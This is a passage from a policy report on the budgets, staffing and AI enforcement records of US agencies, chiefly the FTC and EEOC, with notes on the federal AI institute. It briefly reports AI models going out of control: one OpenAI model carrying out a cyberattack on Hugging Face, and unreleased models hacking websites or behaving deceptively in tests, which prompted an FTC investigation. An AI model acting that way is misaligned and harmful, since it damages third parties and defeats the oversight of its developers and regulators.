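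Other members of Congress want to give the institute a permanent legal basis. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what the institute receives but $7 million less than the president requested. It would also rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The committee did not settle the institute's budget or the number of "critical technical experts" it may hire. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to raise the budget to $100 million a year. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on the experts but withdrew that amendment because the right number was not yet clear, Roll Call reported. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a larger budget and promised to work on the figure. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100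 million.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte said this "underscores the urgency" of the institute's mission and repeated that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed only that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources".

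There are reasonable grounds for caution about the larger figure, $100 million. NIST left a quarter of its FY2025 AI money uncommitted, and a tenfold increase would require it to hire quickly in a field where companies pay far more. Much of the money could go to computing and outside contracts, but NIST would still need people to manage them. The $100 million would also be almost 14% of the laboratory total in the House bill. Unless Congress enlarged that total, the money would have to come from other NIST research.

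In February 2026, Senators Young and Cantwell, who both signed the 2024 letter, joined two colleagues in introducing a bill on AI standards, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026). In October Cantwell published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In the House, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader plan that would establish the institute in law, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws.

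Other bills pending in December 2026 would put a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department. A regulator can compel companies to act, so it would need investigators and lawyers as well as people who test models. If Congress passed such a bill, the department would have an AI enforcement budget for the first time, and the institute's $10 million would be a poor guide to what the regulator would cost.

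## The Federal Trade Commission's money, technologists and AI cases

The FTC employs investigators and lawyers, which the institute lacks, and Congress gave it $383.6 million for FY2026. Its budget has no line labeled AI enforcement, and the same money pays for merger reviews, antitrust lawsuits and work against robocalls. The agency's divisions, technologists and cases therefore give a better idea of its AI work than the total does.

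### Where the money comes from

| Fiscal year | FTC budget | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | $430.0 million | |
| FY2024 | About $426 million | Down about 1% |
| FY2025 | $425.7 million | Almost none |
| FY2026 | $383.6 million | Down about 10% |
| FY2027 | $426.7 million requested | Up about 11% if granted |

In the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Budget Justification*, Lina Khan, then the chair, asked for $535 million, nearly a quarter more than the agency had received in FY2023. House Republicans proposed a bill that would cut $37 million from the existing level, according to *A Compromise to Fund the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology* (Frazier, 2024). Congress held the budget steady in FY2025, then cut it by $42.1 million a year later.

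Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman in January 2025, asked for most of that money back. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $43.1 million more than Congress provided for FY2026. The increase looks like only $1 million because the agency used the FY2025 budget as its starting point.

Most of the FTC's money comes from fees. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and pay a filing fee, which the two agencies split equally. Telemarketers pay for access to the Do Not Call Registry. In FY2025 the FTC collected about $282 million in merger fees and $18 million in Do Not Call fees. It was not allowed to spend about $8 million of this, and the Treasury supplied another $134 million.

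Congress fixes the FTC's total budget, and each dollar of merger fees reduces the Treasury's share, so a busy year for mergers doesn't give the agency more to spend. The FTC expected $24.3 million less in merger fees for FY2027 than in its FY2026 estimate, so it asked the Treasury for $25.3 million more.

The agency can also keep unspent money. It finished FY2025 with about $62 million uncommitted, more than the FY2026 cut. That money could soften the cut for only a year or so.

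### What can stand in for an AI budget

The closest substitute for an AI enforcement budget is the cost of the consumer protection divisions that cover the subjects AI cases usually involve. The Division of Advertising Practices handles false claims about products, and Marketing Practices handles frauds such as fake business opportunities. Privacy and Identity Protection covers the misuse of personal data, including photographs of faces. Litigation Technology and Analysis helps lawyers manage the technical tools they use in investigations.

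| Consumer protection division | Planned FTEs, FY2026 | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising Practices | 69 | $17.3 million |
| Marketing Practices | 75 | $18.8 million |
| Privacy and Identity Protection | 71 | $17.8 million |
| Litigation Technology and Analysis | 38 | $9.6 million |
| Total | 253 | $63.5 million |

These figures are the FTC's plans from before it adjusted to the FY2026 cut, and they leave out shared costs such as rent. Even so, $63.5 million is far too high as a measure of AI enforcement. In FY2025 the FTC filed 40 complaints in federal court and nine in its own administrative system, on subjects ranging from gym memberships to health insurance. Its budget document highlights only two cases under the heading of AI fraud.

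The FTC doesn't publish how much staff time it spends on AI. If AI took up a tenth of staff time in these four divisions, AI enforcement would cost them about $6 million a year. At a quarter, it would cost about $16 million. Either figure is a small part of the FTC's total budget, the number people usually quote.

### The Office of Technology

The FTC set up its Office of Technology in February 2023, two months before it signed the joint statement on AI. The agency had long created specialist units when a new medium appeared. A board that reviewed magazine advertisements began reviewing radio advertisements in 1934, and an Internet Lab opened in 1999 to capture web pages as evidence. The chief technologist, a post the FTC had had since 2011, took charge of the new office.

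The FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024) gives the office three tasks: helping with investigations and lawsuits, advising the commission on policy and research, and following new technologies and markets. The first is the most important for enforcement capacity. If the FTC is investigating an online platform, for example, a lawyer may know that the company claims to anonymize its data but not what to ask next. A technologist can ask where the anonymization takes place and whether the company first collects data that identifies people. Technologists also help analyze what a company hands over and design a remedy that will work.

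In 2023 the office's staff worked with FTC lawyers on a research inquiry into cloud computing, the rented computing power that most AI companies depend on. They chose the questions, held a public panel and sorted the replies, some of which were about the relationship between cloud providers and generative AI. The FTC didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC planned to hire about 12 people for the office, roughly doubling the number of technologists at the agency, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. That suggests the agency would have about two dozen technologists if the hiring went to plan. The FTC gave no headcount in its 2024 report on the office and has no separate budget line for it.

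Khan's FY2025 request would have added nine posts to the office's two dozen. The FTC wanted its own software engineers, designers and researchers so that it could rely less on outside experts. It also wanted ten more people in consumer protection, partly to deal with AI in advertising. Congress didn't provide the extra money.

Frazier proposed a compromise to protect the office. Republicans in Congress objected mainly to the FTC's attempts to write new rules, so Frazier suggested that its technologists work almost entirely on "6(b) studies". Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can order companies to answer questions about their business without alleging wrongdoing, and then publish what it learns. Both parties value these studies. But the technologists would then have had little time for investigations.

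The Office of Technology lost staff soon after the change of administration, in firings that Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025) reported across several parts of the FTC. The office was still on the agency's *Organization Chart* (2025) in December 2025, and the April 2026 budget request lists it among the offices that support the FTC's bureaus. By then its public work had almost disappeared. In August 2026, the newest post on its blog was still one that Stephanie Nguyen, the chief technologist under Khan, had published three days before Trump took office.

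The FTC also deleted some of the older entries, including posts about AI risks and open-source models, according to TechCrunch's *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC public affairs director, said he was "shocked" that the agency was so out of line with the White House, which supports open-source AI. Companies use such posts to work out how the FTC interprets the law, though deleting one doesn't weaken a lawsuit.

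### Fewer people

The FTC had more than 1,700 employees in 1980 and 1,349 in 2024, Frazier reports. It planned for 1,388 full-time equivalents in FY2024 and 1,183 in FY2026. Over the same period, planned staffing in consumer protection, which brings most of the agency's AI cases, fell about 14%, from 681 to 583.

Godoy of Reuters reported in May 2025 that 94 employees had left the FTC that year, leaving 1,221. The agency had fired a few recent hires and was offering buyouts to others. Ferguson considered about 1,100 a healthy number for the agency's budget and said Khan had hired more people than it could afford. He was confident in the smaller staff, partly because the FTC was moving away from rulemaking. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025) quotes him as wanting a level "we can actually afford given our current appropriation".

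Khan's own figures support part of that argument. In the FY2025 request, the FTC estimated that it would need another $30.4 million just to keep its existing staff, mainly because of pay raises. With a flat budget, it had to lose people or cut something else. Congress then took away $42.1 million, so even a staff of 1,183 may have been more than the agency could afford in FY2026.

Even so, the smaller agency may not be able to do the same work. Khan had told Congress that in antitrust cases the other side's lawyers and experts could outnumber the FTC's by ten to one. An AI company can presumably hire on the same scale, and it knows its own software far better than any investigator does.

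### Rytr, from investigation to reversal

The FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, went through all the usual stages of an FTC action and one additional stage. One of the assistant's features turned a few words from a user into a finished product review, often with details the user had not supplied.

FTC investigations are normally confidential. The staff can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions. In this case, the FTC said its staff found that some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews and a few had produced tens of thousands, many of them potentially false.

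A majority of the commissioners then voted for a complaint accusing Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and of an unfair practice. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended harm.

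The commission approved the complaint three to two, with Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, and his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak voting against it. Ferguson argued that the FTC should not treat a general tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The majority had evidence of how many reviews people generated, but much less evidence of what they did with them. Still, it is hard to think of an honest use for tens of thousands of reviews from one subscriber.

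Rytr settled, and in September 2024 the FTC published a proposed order banning the company from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. After a public comment period, the commissioners made the order final. It required no payment, but each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000.

Most cases end there, but on 22 December 2025 the FTC reopened the order and set it aside. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review the previous administration's orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the agency had adopted the position in his dissent.

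### The AI cases of 2021 to 2026

Rytr was one of five cases that the FTC announced in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Three others were against businesses that promised easy income from online stores, and the FTC got their operations suspended (Claims Journal, 2024). The fifth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, according to Ballard Spahr's *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*.

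The table below lists the main cases. Most of the case names up to January 2025 come from a list of AI work the FTC (2025) compiled in the last days of Khan's term. "Deception" and "unfairness" refer to the FTC Act.

| Year | Company | Alleged conduct | Legal basis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misled users of a photo app about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Deception | Delete the photos and the models trained on them |
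| 2022 | Kurbo (WW, formerly Weight Watchers) | Collected children's data through a diet app without parents' consent | Children's privacy law | $1.5 million penalty; delete data and algorithms |
| 2023 | Ring | Let staff view private videos and used customers' videos to train algorithms without consent | Deception and unfairness | $5.8 million; delete videos and the models built from them |
| 2023 | Automators AI | Promised high returns from AI-powered online stores | Deception; Business Opportunity Rule | Ban on selling business opportunities; surrender of assets |
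| 2023 | Rite Aid | Used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | Unfairness; breach of an earlier order | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance; delete images and algorithms |
| 2024 | DoNotPay | Claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer | Deception | $193,000 and a notice to customers |
| 2024 | Rytr | Sold a tool that could generate fake reviews | Unfairness; supplying the means to deceive | Ban on review generators, set aside in 2025 |
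| 2024 | Ascend Ecom | Promised thousands of dollars a month through AI tools | Deception; Business Opportunity Rule | Ban and a $25 million judgment, partly suspended |
| 2024 | Empire Holdings; FBA Machine | Promised income from AI-powered online stores | Deception; Business Opportunity Rule | Operations suspended while the cases continued |
| 2024 | Evolv | Exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons | Deception | Ban on such claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
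| 2024 | IntelliVision | Claimed without adequate evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias | Deception | Ban on misleading claims about accuracy and bias |
| 2025 | Workado | Advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate | Deception | Ban on misleading claims; notice to customers |
| 2026 | Cox Media Group and two other firms | Falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service | Deception | $930,000 in total |

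Most of these cases are about what a company said about its AI, and they are often easy to explain to a judge. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53%, only slightly better than tossing a coin. The FTC needs someone who can arrange or assess such a test, but it doesn't have to look inside the model.

The online-store cases needed even less technical knowledge, because promises of easy money are an old kind of fraud and AI was mainly a new way to make them believable. *Automators AI Case Signals Growing FTC Scrutiny for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying that the defendants "preyed on consumers looking to provide for their families".

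The Rite Aid case comes closest to the harms described in the 2023 joint statement. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow or search customers or call the police. The FTC alleged that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. It charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice, so it could act on that pattern without showing that the company meant to discriminate.

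No other case in the table is directly about discriminatory results. The IntelliVision case was narrower, concerning the company's claim that its product had no bias. Few of the FTC's more than a dozen AI cases therefore did much for the people for whom critics such as Joy Buolamwini sought resources.

### Deleting models and recovering money

The FTC has required some companies to delete models trained on data they had no right to use, such as photographs, as well as the data itself. Deleting only the data would leave a company with most of the benefit, because the model has already been trained on it. Everalbum, Kurbo, Ring and Rite Aid received such orders. So did Edmodo, an education platform, and Avast, a security software company, in privacy cases that otherwise had little to do with AI.

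Deletion can cost a company more than a fine and may deter others from taking data without permission. It works best when the model is narrow and the company can tell which data went into it. None of these orders involved a large general-purpose model, which would be far more expensive to replace. A court might well hesitate to order the deletion of such a model when only a small part of its training data was unlawful.

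In April 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to recover money for victims of unlawful conduct. The agency had relied for decades on section 13(b) of the FTC Act to do this, but the Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section lets the agency ask a court to stop unlawful conduct, not recover money for the victims.

The FTC can still get money in other ways. A company may agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did. The FTC can also seek refunds or penalties if a company has broken a specific rule or certain other statutes, such as the children's privacy law. Otherwise it must win an administrative case and then go to court to show that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which can take years.

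These limits help explain the remedies in the table. The largest, the $25 million judgment against Ascend, came in a case where the FTC could use its Business Opportunity Rule. Rite Aid's customers received nothing because no similar rule covers facial recognition. A larger budget would let the FTC run more of the slow two-stage cases, but only Congress can restore the power the Court removed.

### The change of direction since January 2025

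Ferguson's stated approach to AI sounds much like Khan's. He has said that comprehensive regulation at the start of a possible technological revolution "would be foolish", and that for now the FTC should enforce existing law in the same way whether or not AI is involved (quoted in Shadow AI Watch, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called this a hands-off approach to AI governance that still allows cases against fraud and false claims. The Workado and Cox Media Group orders are examples of such cases.

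The two chairs disagreed about how far existing law reaches. Both would sue a company that lied about its chatbot, but only Khan would sue one whose product made it easy for other people to lie. Ferguson also had less interest in studying new practices that might be harmful. The Record reported that in January 2025 he cut off public comments on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data and algorithms to charge customers different prices. The Record also quoted Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who expected the FTC to do less about companies that trade in personal data.

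Trump removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. By April 2026, its only members were Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, and the other three seats were vacant. The two could still approve cases, but no commissioner from the other party remained to publish a dissent like Ferguson's in the Rytr case.

The FTC expanded its work on children and chatbots. In September 2025 it used its 6(b) power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, about companion chatbots. It asked about advertising, safety and the handling of personal data. The inquiry was similar to the studies Frazier had recommended, though it came from a chairman who had cut the agency's staff.

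The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, gave the FTC another law to enforce. It requires websites to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC planned to let people report sites that don't comply through an online system, and then to investigate and sue. By August 2026 its website had a link for such reports. The law addresses a serious present harm, but the agency has to enforce it with fewer people and, in FY2026, less money.

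In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that went well beyond treating AI like any other product. Under the proposal, AI companies might be breaking the FTC Act if their chatbots give answers reflecting "ideological objectives" or if they train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups, according to *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026). Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that the agency also warned companies against altering a model's output to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states.

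In 2023 the FTC warned companies that AI tools with discriminatory effects could break the same law. A developer might now worry that trying to prevent those effects would also break it. The case for the proposal is reasonable when a company promises neutral answers and secretly slants them, since that would be ordinary deception. It is much weaker when the company openly explains what it has done.

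Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the FTC's approach to AI with its 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children. The Washington Post mocked the agency at the time as a "great national nanny", and Congress reduced its powers. Ferguson and Holyoak had themselves accused Khan's FTC of exceeding the authority Congress gave it.

### The investigation of AI developers

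The FTC's most ambitious AI investigation concerns safety. At the end of September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency had opened it earlier in the year. OpenAI and Anthropic are two leading AI developers, and METR is the research group whose tests the institute has been able to use.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. It wanted marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026),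 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC has no general power to decide whether a model is safe. To bring a case, it would have to show that a company misled people about its safeguards, or that poor safeguards caused an injury that meets the test for unfairness. That explains why it asked for marketing materials as well as incident reports. A model that breaks into a website during testing may be dangerous even if no consumer was deceived.

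This investigation also weakens the usual division between the institute and the enforcement agencies, because the FTC is looking into models that escape control or carry out cyberattacks. The FTC can compel a company to answer, but the technologists it hired to interpret the answers work in an office that has lost staff since 2025.

Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. It also expected to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has been pressing AI companies over safety incidents, so he helps direct the administration's AI policy while leading an investigation of the companies it affects. If the FTC brings a case, the companies will probably use his dual role against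 the agency.

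## The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's money, staff and AI work

The EEOC has to deal with all of the roughly 88,000 discrimination charges that workers and job applicants file each year, while the FTC can mostly choose which companies to investigate. Congress gave the EEOC $435.4 million for FY2026, more than it gave the FTC, but existing obligations take up nearly all of it, leaving little for work on AI.

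### A flat budget and more charges

| Fiscal year | Budget | FTEs | New charges | Charges pending at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | $455.0 million | 2,173 | 81,055 | 51,100 |
| FY2024 | $455.0 million | 2,162 planned | 88,531 | 52,080 |
| FY2025 | $455.0 million | 2,027 | 88,201 | 49,807 |
| FY2026 | $435.4 million | 1,803 planned | 88,201 forecast | 44,540 forecast |
| FY2027, president's request | $455.5 million | 1,850 planned | 88,201 forecast | 32,735 forecast |
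| FY2027, House bill | $379.5 million | | | |

Most of the budget figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The staffing and charge figures are from the EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Budget Justification* (2024) and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026).

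The EEOC requested $481.1 million for FY2024 in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023) and $488.2 million for FY2025, but Congress held its budget at $455 million both years. In the FY2024 deal, Congress also asked the agency for more detail on its approach to regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Proposes $455 Million for EEOC, Requests AI Feedback* (2024).

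According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025), a Senate committee proposed keeping the EEOC's funding at $455 million for FY2026. Congress instead adopted President Trump's lower figure, a cut of about 4%.

Trump then asked Congress to restore the money in FY2027, but House Republicans proposed a further cut. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, puts the House figure at $380 million, $55 million below FY2026 and $75 million below the request. These figures imply $435 million for FY2026 and a request of $455 million, which match the table after rounding. Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026) gives a more exact House figure of $379.5 million, a 12.8% cut. Congress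 had not settled the FY2027 funding by early December 2026.

Even a flat budget pays for less work each year. The EEOC spent $325.6 million on pay and benefits in FY2023 and $341.6 million in FY2025, although it had 146 fewer full-time-equivalent employees. For FY2026 it planned $314.1 million for pay and benefits, $34.8 million for rent, and $30 million for the state, local and tribal agencies that share its work. Those three items take 87% of the budget, leaving $56.5 million for computers, security, travel, expert witnesses and everything else.

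The House bill would cover what those three items cost in FY2026, with less than $1 million left over. The agency would almost certainly have to cut staff again.

### Fewer people, higher targets

The EEOC had more than 3,390 employees in 1980 and fewer than 2,000 by 2020. Its staff then grew to 2,331 by the end of FY2023. The EEOC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2026 Management Challenges* reports about 2,170 employees at the start of FY2025 and projects fewer than 1,700 in FY2026. Employees had retired or accepted the Trump administration's offer to resign after a period of paid leave, and a hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing them.

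AFGE, a federal employees' union, puts EEOC staffing at 1,814 full-time equivalents at the end of FY2025. The EEOC's own figure is higher, at 2,027, probably because it covers the whole year.

With this smaller staff, the agency plans to resolve more charges. It resolved about 37 per FTE in FY2023 and 45 in FY2025, and its FY2027 forecast implies 54. The inspector general doubted that the EEOC could sustain even its earlier output. Better software for handling new complaints might close some of the gap, but investigators would probably also have to spend less time on each charge, even though cases about hiring software usually need more.

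### From a charge to a lawsuit

Suppose a 58-year-old accountant applies for a job online, is rejected and suspects age discrimination. She can file a charge with the EEOC, generally within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state. Staff sort charges by how likely an investigation is to find discrimination, and put more effort into the stronger ones.

The agency may first offer mediation, which settled 7,929 charges in FY2025, or 70% of those it tried to mediate. Otherwise, an investigator collects evidence and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer discriminated. If there is, the EEOC invites the employer to negotiate a remedy, a process called conciliation. Conciliation succeeded 46.7% of the time in FY2023. The agency can sue a private employer only after conciliation fails. If the EEOC drops the charge, the accountant can still hire a lawyer and sue the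 employer.

Few charges lead to an EEOC lawsuit. The agency filed 143 suits in FY2023, its second-highest total in twelve years, and ended that year with 160 trial attorneys. In FY2025 it filed 94, or one for about every 940 new charges.

### Why hiring software fits the process badly

This process depends on the accountant noticing that something is wrong. Unlike a worker whose manager jokes about age, she has only a polite email to go on. She doesn't know whether a person read her application, what a program measured, or how younger applicants fared. Her charge would rest on little more than suspicion, so staff would probably give it low priority. If she learns a year later that the employer used a screening program, the deadline will have passed.

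An investigator who did take up the charge would need the employer's records on everyone who applied, and perhaps help from the company that made the software, because bias in a program usually shows up only as a pattern across hundreds of decisions. The EEOC began FY2023 with 454 available investigators and received 81,055 charges that year, nearly 180 for each investigator, though hiring during the year eased the load. Few investigators probably had time to reconstruct an employer's hiring data because of one complaint with little evidence.

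The agency runs a separate program for systemic cases, in which a policy or pattern affects many people. In FY2025 it successfully resolved 444 such investigations and obtained over $55 million for 1,823 workers. In its FY2025 request, the agency asked to hire more lead investigators, labor economists and other experts for this work, all of whom would be useful in a case about an algorithm.

The commission can investigate even if no applicant complains. Any of its members can file what is called a commissioner charge, which staff then investigate like any other. For suspected age or pay discrimination, the agency can open an investigation without a charge. A commissioner worried about a popular screening program could therefore base a charge on published research, without waiting for a rejected applicant to work out what had happened.

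Andrea Lucas, the current chair, filed a commissioner charge against Columbia University over antisemitism, and the university settled that charge and several others for $21 million. The EEOC calls this its largest public settlement in almost 20 years. Because charges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any commissioner has filed one over hiring software.

### The initiative of 2021

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, launched an agency-wide initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness in 2021. The agency held a public hearing with expert witnesses, ran listening sessions and gathered information about how employers use hiring technology. It also published two guidance documents.

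The first, in 2022, dealt with disability. Employers can break the law if their software screens out people who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation, such as a different way of taking a test. A program that scores video interviews, for example, may mark down an applicant with a speech impediment even if the job requires little speaking.

The second document, in 2023, applied Title VII to selection software and explained how employers can check a program's results with the "four-fifths rule", an older rule of thumb. If a program accepts 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 50% of the men's. A ratio below 80% suggests that the program may have a disparate impact, although it doesn't prove a violation. The EEOC also warned employers that they could be responsible for a discriminatory tool even if another company designed it.

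In May 2023 the agency trained its field staff to recognize and investigate systemic discrimination involving AI. It estimated that at least 90% of investigators and trial attorneys attended. The training was probably the initiative's most practical contribution to enforcement, since any of these people might receive a charge about hiring software.

In its FY2025 budget request, the EEOC asked for $1.17 million for "Addressing Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness", about a quarter of one percent of the total. That would pay for about seven people at the agency's average cost per employee, but the EEOC listed the money as program support, separately from pay, so it may have intended it for training, contracts or software. Congress then gave the agency none of the overall increase it had requested, so any AI work had to be funded from the existing $455 million, along with everything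 else the agency did.

The staffing tables have no line for AI either. The EEOC planned to use a fast-track hiring authority to recruit computer scientists, engineers and other specialists to work on AI, but did not say how many it wanted or whether they would investigate employers.

### One lawsuit and one brief

The initiative's enforcement record consists of one lawsuit and one brief in a case brought by another party. In the lawsuit, *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, filed in 2022, the agency alleged that a company that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. More than 200 qualified applicants were rejected this way.

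One rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, was offered an interview, and so discovered the rule. In 2023 iTutorGroup settled for $365,000, less than $1,830 per rejected applicant, and denied wrongdoing.

The alleged program applied a fixed age limit, which a clerk with a list of instructions could have done. It still meets the broad definition of an automated system in the 2023 joint statement, and people often describe this as the EEOC's first AI discrimination case. The EEOC didn't need to analyze a complicated model or rely on disparate impact, because the rule itself was evidence of intent. The applicant's test also worked unusually well because the rule was simple. A program that weighs hundreds of details might give two different answers for reasons unrelated to age.

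Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and said he was turned down every time. He sued Workday for discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday*, and the company replied that it was not the employer and that the law did not cover it. In an April 2024 brief, the EEOC told the court that if Mobley's allegations were true, the law could cover a company like Workday as an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an indirect employer. The EEOC took no position on whether the allegations were true.

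That July the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The ruling matters for an agency with few lawyers because a successful case against one software company could change hiring at many employers, whereas the settlement with iTutorGroup bound only iTutorGroup. Writing a brief also costs far less than running a lawsuit, though Mobley's own lawyers still had to find the evidence.

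In March 2024 the EEOC told Congress that it expected to bring cases about AI and automated systems, "particularly in the hiring process". Its case against iTutorGroup still appears to be the only one. The agency's training and guidance may have persuaded some employers to check their software without a lawsuit, but there is no way to count those employers.

### Ten months without a quorum

In January 2025 Trump removed Burrows and another Democratic commissioner, leaving two members on a five-seat commission. Without a quorum of three, the EEOC could start only routine lawsuits. It regained a quorum in November.

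The EEOC kept working without a quorum. It filed 94 lawsuits in FY2025, including ten about religious discrimination, many of them small enough to count as routine. It had also filed six systemic suits in the first four months of the fiscal year, before losing its quorum. A novel case about a screening algorithm would almost certainly have needed a vote, so the EEOC probably could not have filed such a case for most of 2025, whatever its budget.

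By then the EEOC had also withdrawn its AI guidance, and the president's executive order had told agencies to give disparate impact low priority. The FY2027 request reflects this change. It includes plans to train staff for "pattern and practice disparate treatment cases", which involve large-scale intentional discrimination, but describes no similar training for disparate impact. The EEOC would now be unlikely to pursue a case over the program that accepts 60 men and 30 women.

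The AI section of the same request covers the agency's own use of AI. The EEOC is testing AI tools for transcribing testimony and for legal research, as well as Microsoft Copilot. It wants its lawyers to have tools comparable to those of the private firms they face in court. The inspector general named AI as one of the agency's three main challenges for FY2026, also referring to internal use, partly as a way to cope with fewer staff.

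The EEOC now has a chief AI officer and an AI governance board, and it plans to recruit and train people with AI skills. Their job is to deploy and oversee the agency's own AI systems. The agency may also use chatbots to handle initial inquiries, including those from people who suspect that a program rejected their job application.

### The chair's priorities and the critics

Lucas says the agency had strayed from treating individuals equally towards seeking equal results for groups. "We're not the Equitable Outcomes Commission," Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying. Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes, so in her view an employer that favors women or minorities to improve its diversity figures breaks the law, just as one that excludes them does. In FY2027 Lucas wants to focus on discrimination arising from diversity programs, preferences for foreign workers, bias against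 religious people, and women's right to single-sex spaces at work.

Lucas can also cite the $660 million that the agency recovered for workers in FY2025, according to Gurrieri (2026), in *EEOC Says 2025 Bias Recoveries Hit $660M, Backlog Falls*. Money from systemic investigations more than doubled from the year before. The backlog fell by a little over 4%. Gurrieri called this "a large bite", which seems generous, but the EEOC did it with fewer people.

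Critics object to both the cuts and the EEOC's direction. AFGE called the FY2026 reduction the biggest in the agency's history and said the EEOC needs enough front-line staff to enforce its laws. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, warned that larger caseloads would limit the help staff could give workers. It also noted that Trump wanted the EEOC to enforce another part of disability law with fewer staff.

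Chai Feldblum, an EEOC commissioner from 2009 to 2019, told Fortune that large investigations would be less effective if the agency did not already have the workforce data it collects from employers. These data can suggest which employers deserve a closer look, which is particularly useful when applicants don't know enough about hiring software to complain. They cannot show whom the software rejected.

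Lucas is also asking Congress for a larger budget and 47 more full-time-equivalent staff, while House Republicans want a much smaller budget. The two sides disagree mainly about what the staff should do. Seyfarth Shaw notes that the chair has broad authority over how the commission spends its money, so Burrows could start an AI initiative without a dedicated appropriation and Lucas can shift its staff to other work.

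Lucas's principles would still allow some AI cases, such as one against a program like iTutorGroup's or one that deliberately added points for applicants of a particular race. The agency also expects its cases against diversity programs to require expert witnesses and "large-scale selection data", the records of whom employers chose and rejected. A lawsuit over a hiring algorithm would need the same kind of evidence, so a future chair could use that experience in software cases if the staff who gained it are still at the agency.

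## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money, technologists and AI work

Congress votes each year on the budgets of the FTC and the EEOC, but not on the CFPB's. The bureau's director instead requests money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which must provide it up to a legal limit. This arrangement kept the bureau's funding steady for more than a decade, but it depends on the director being willing to request the money.

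### How the bureau gets its money

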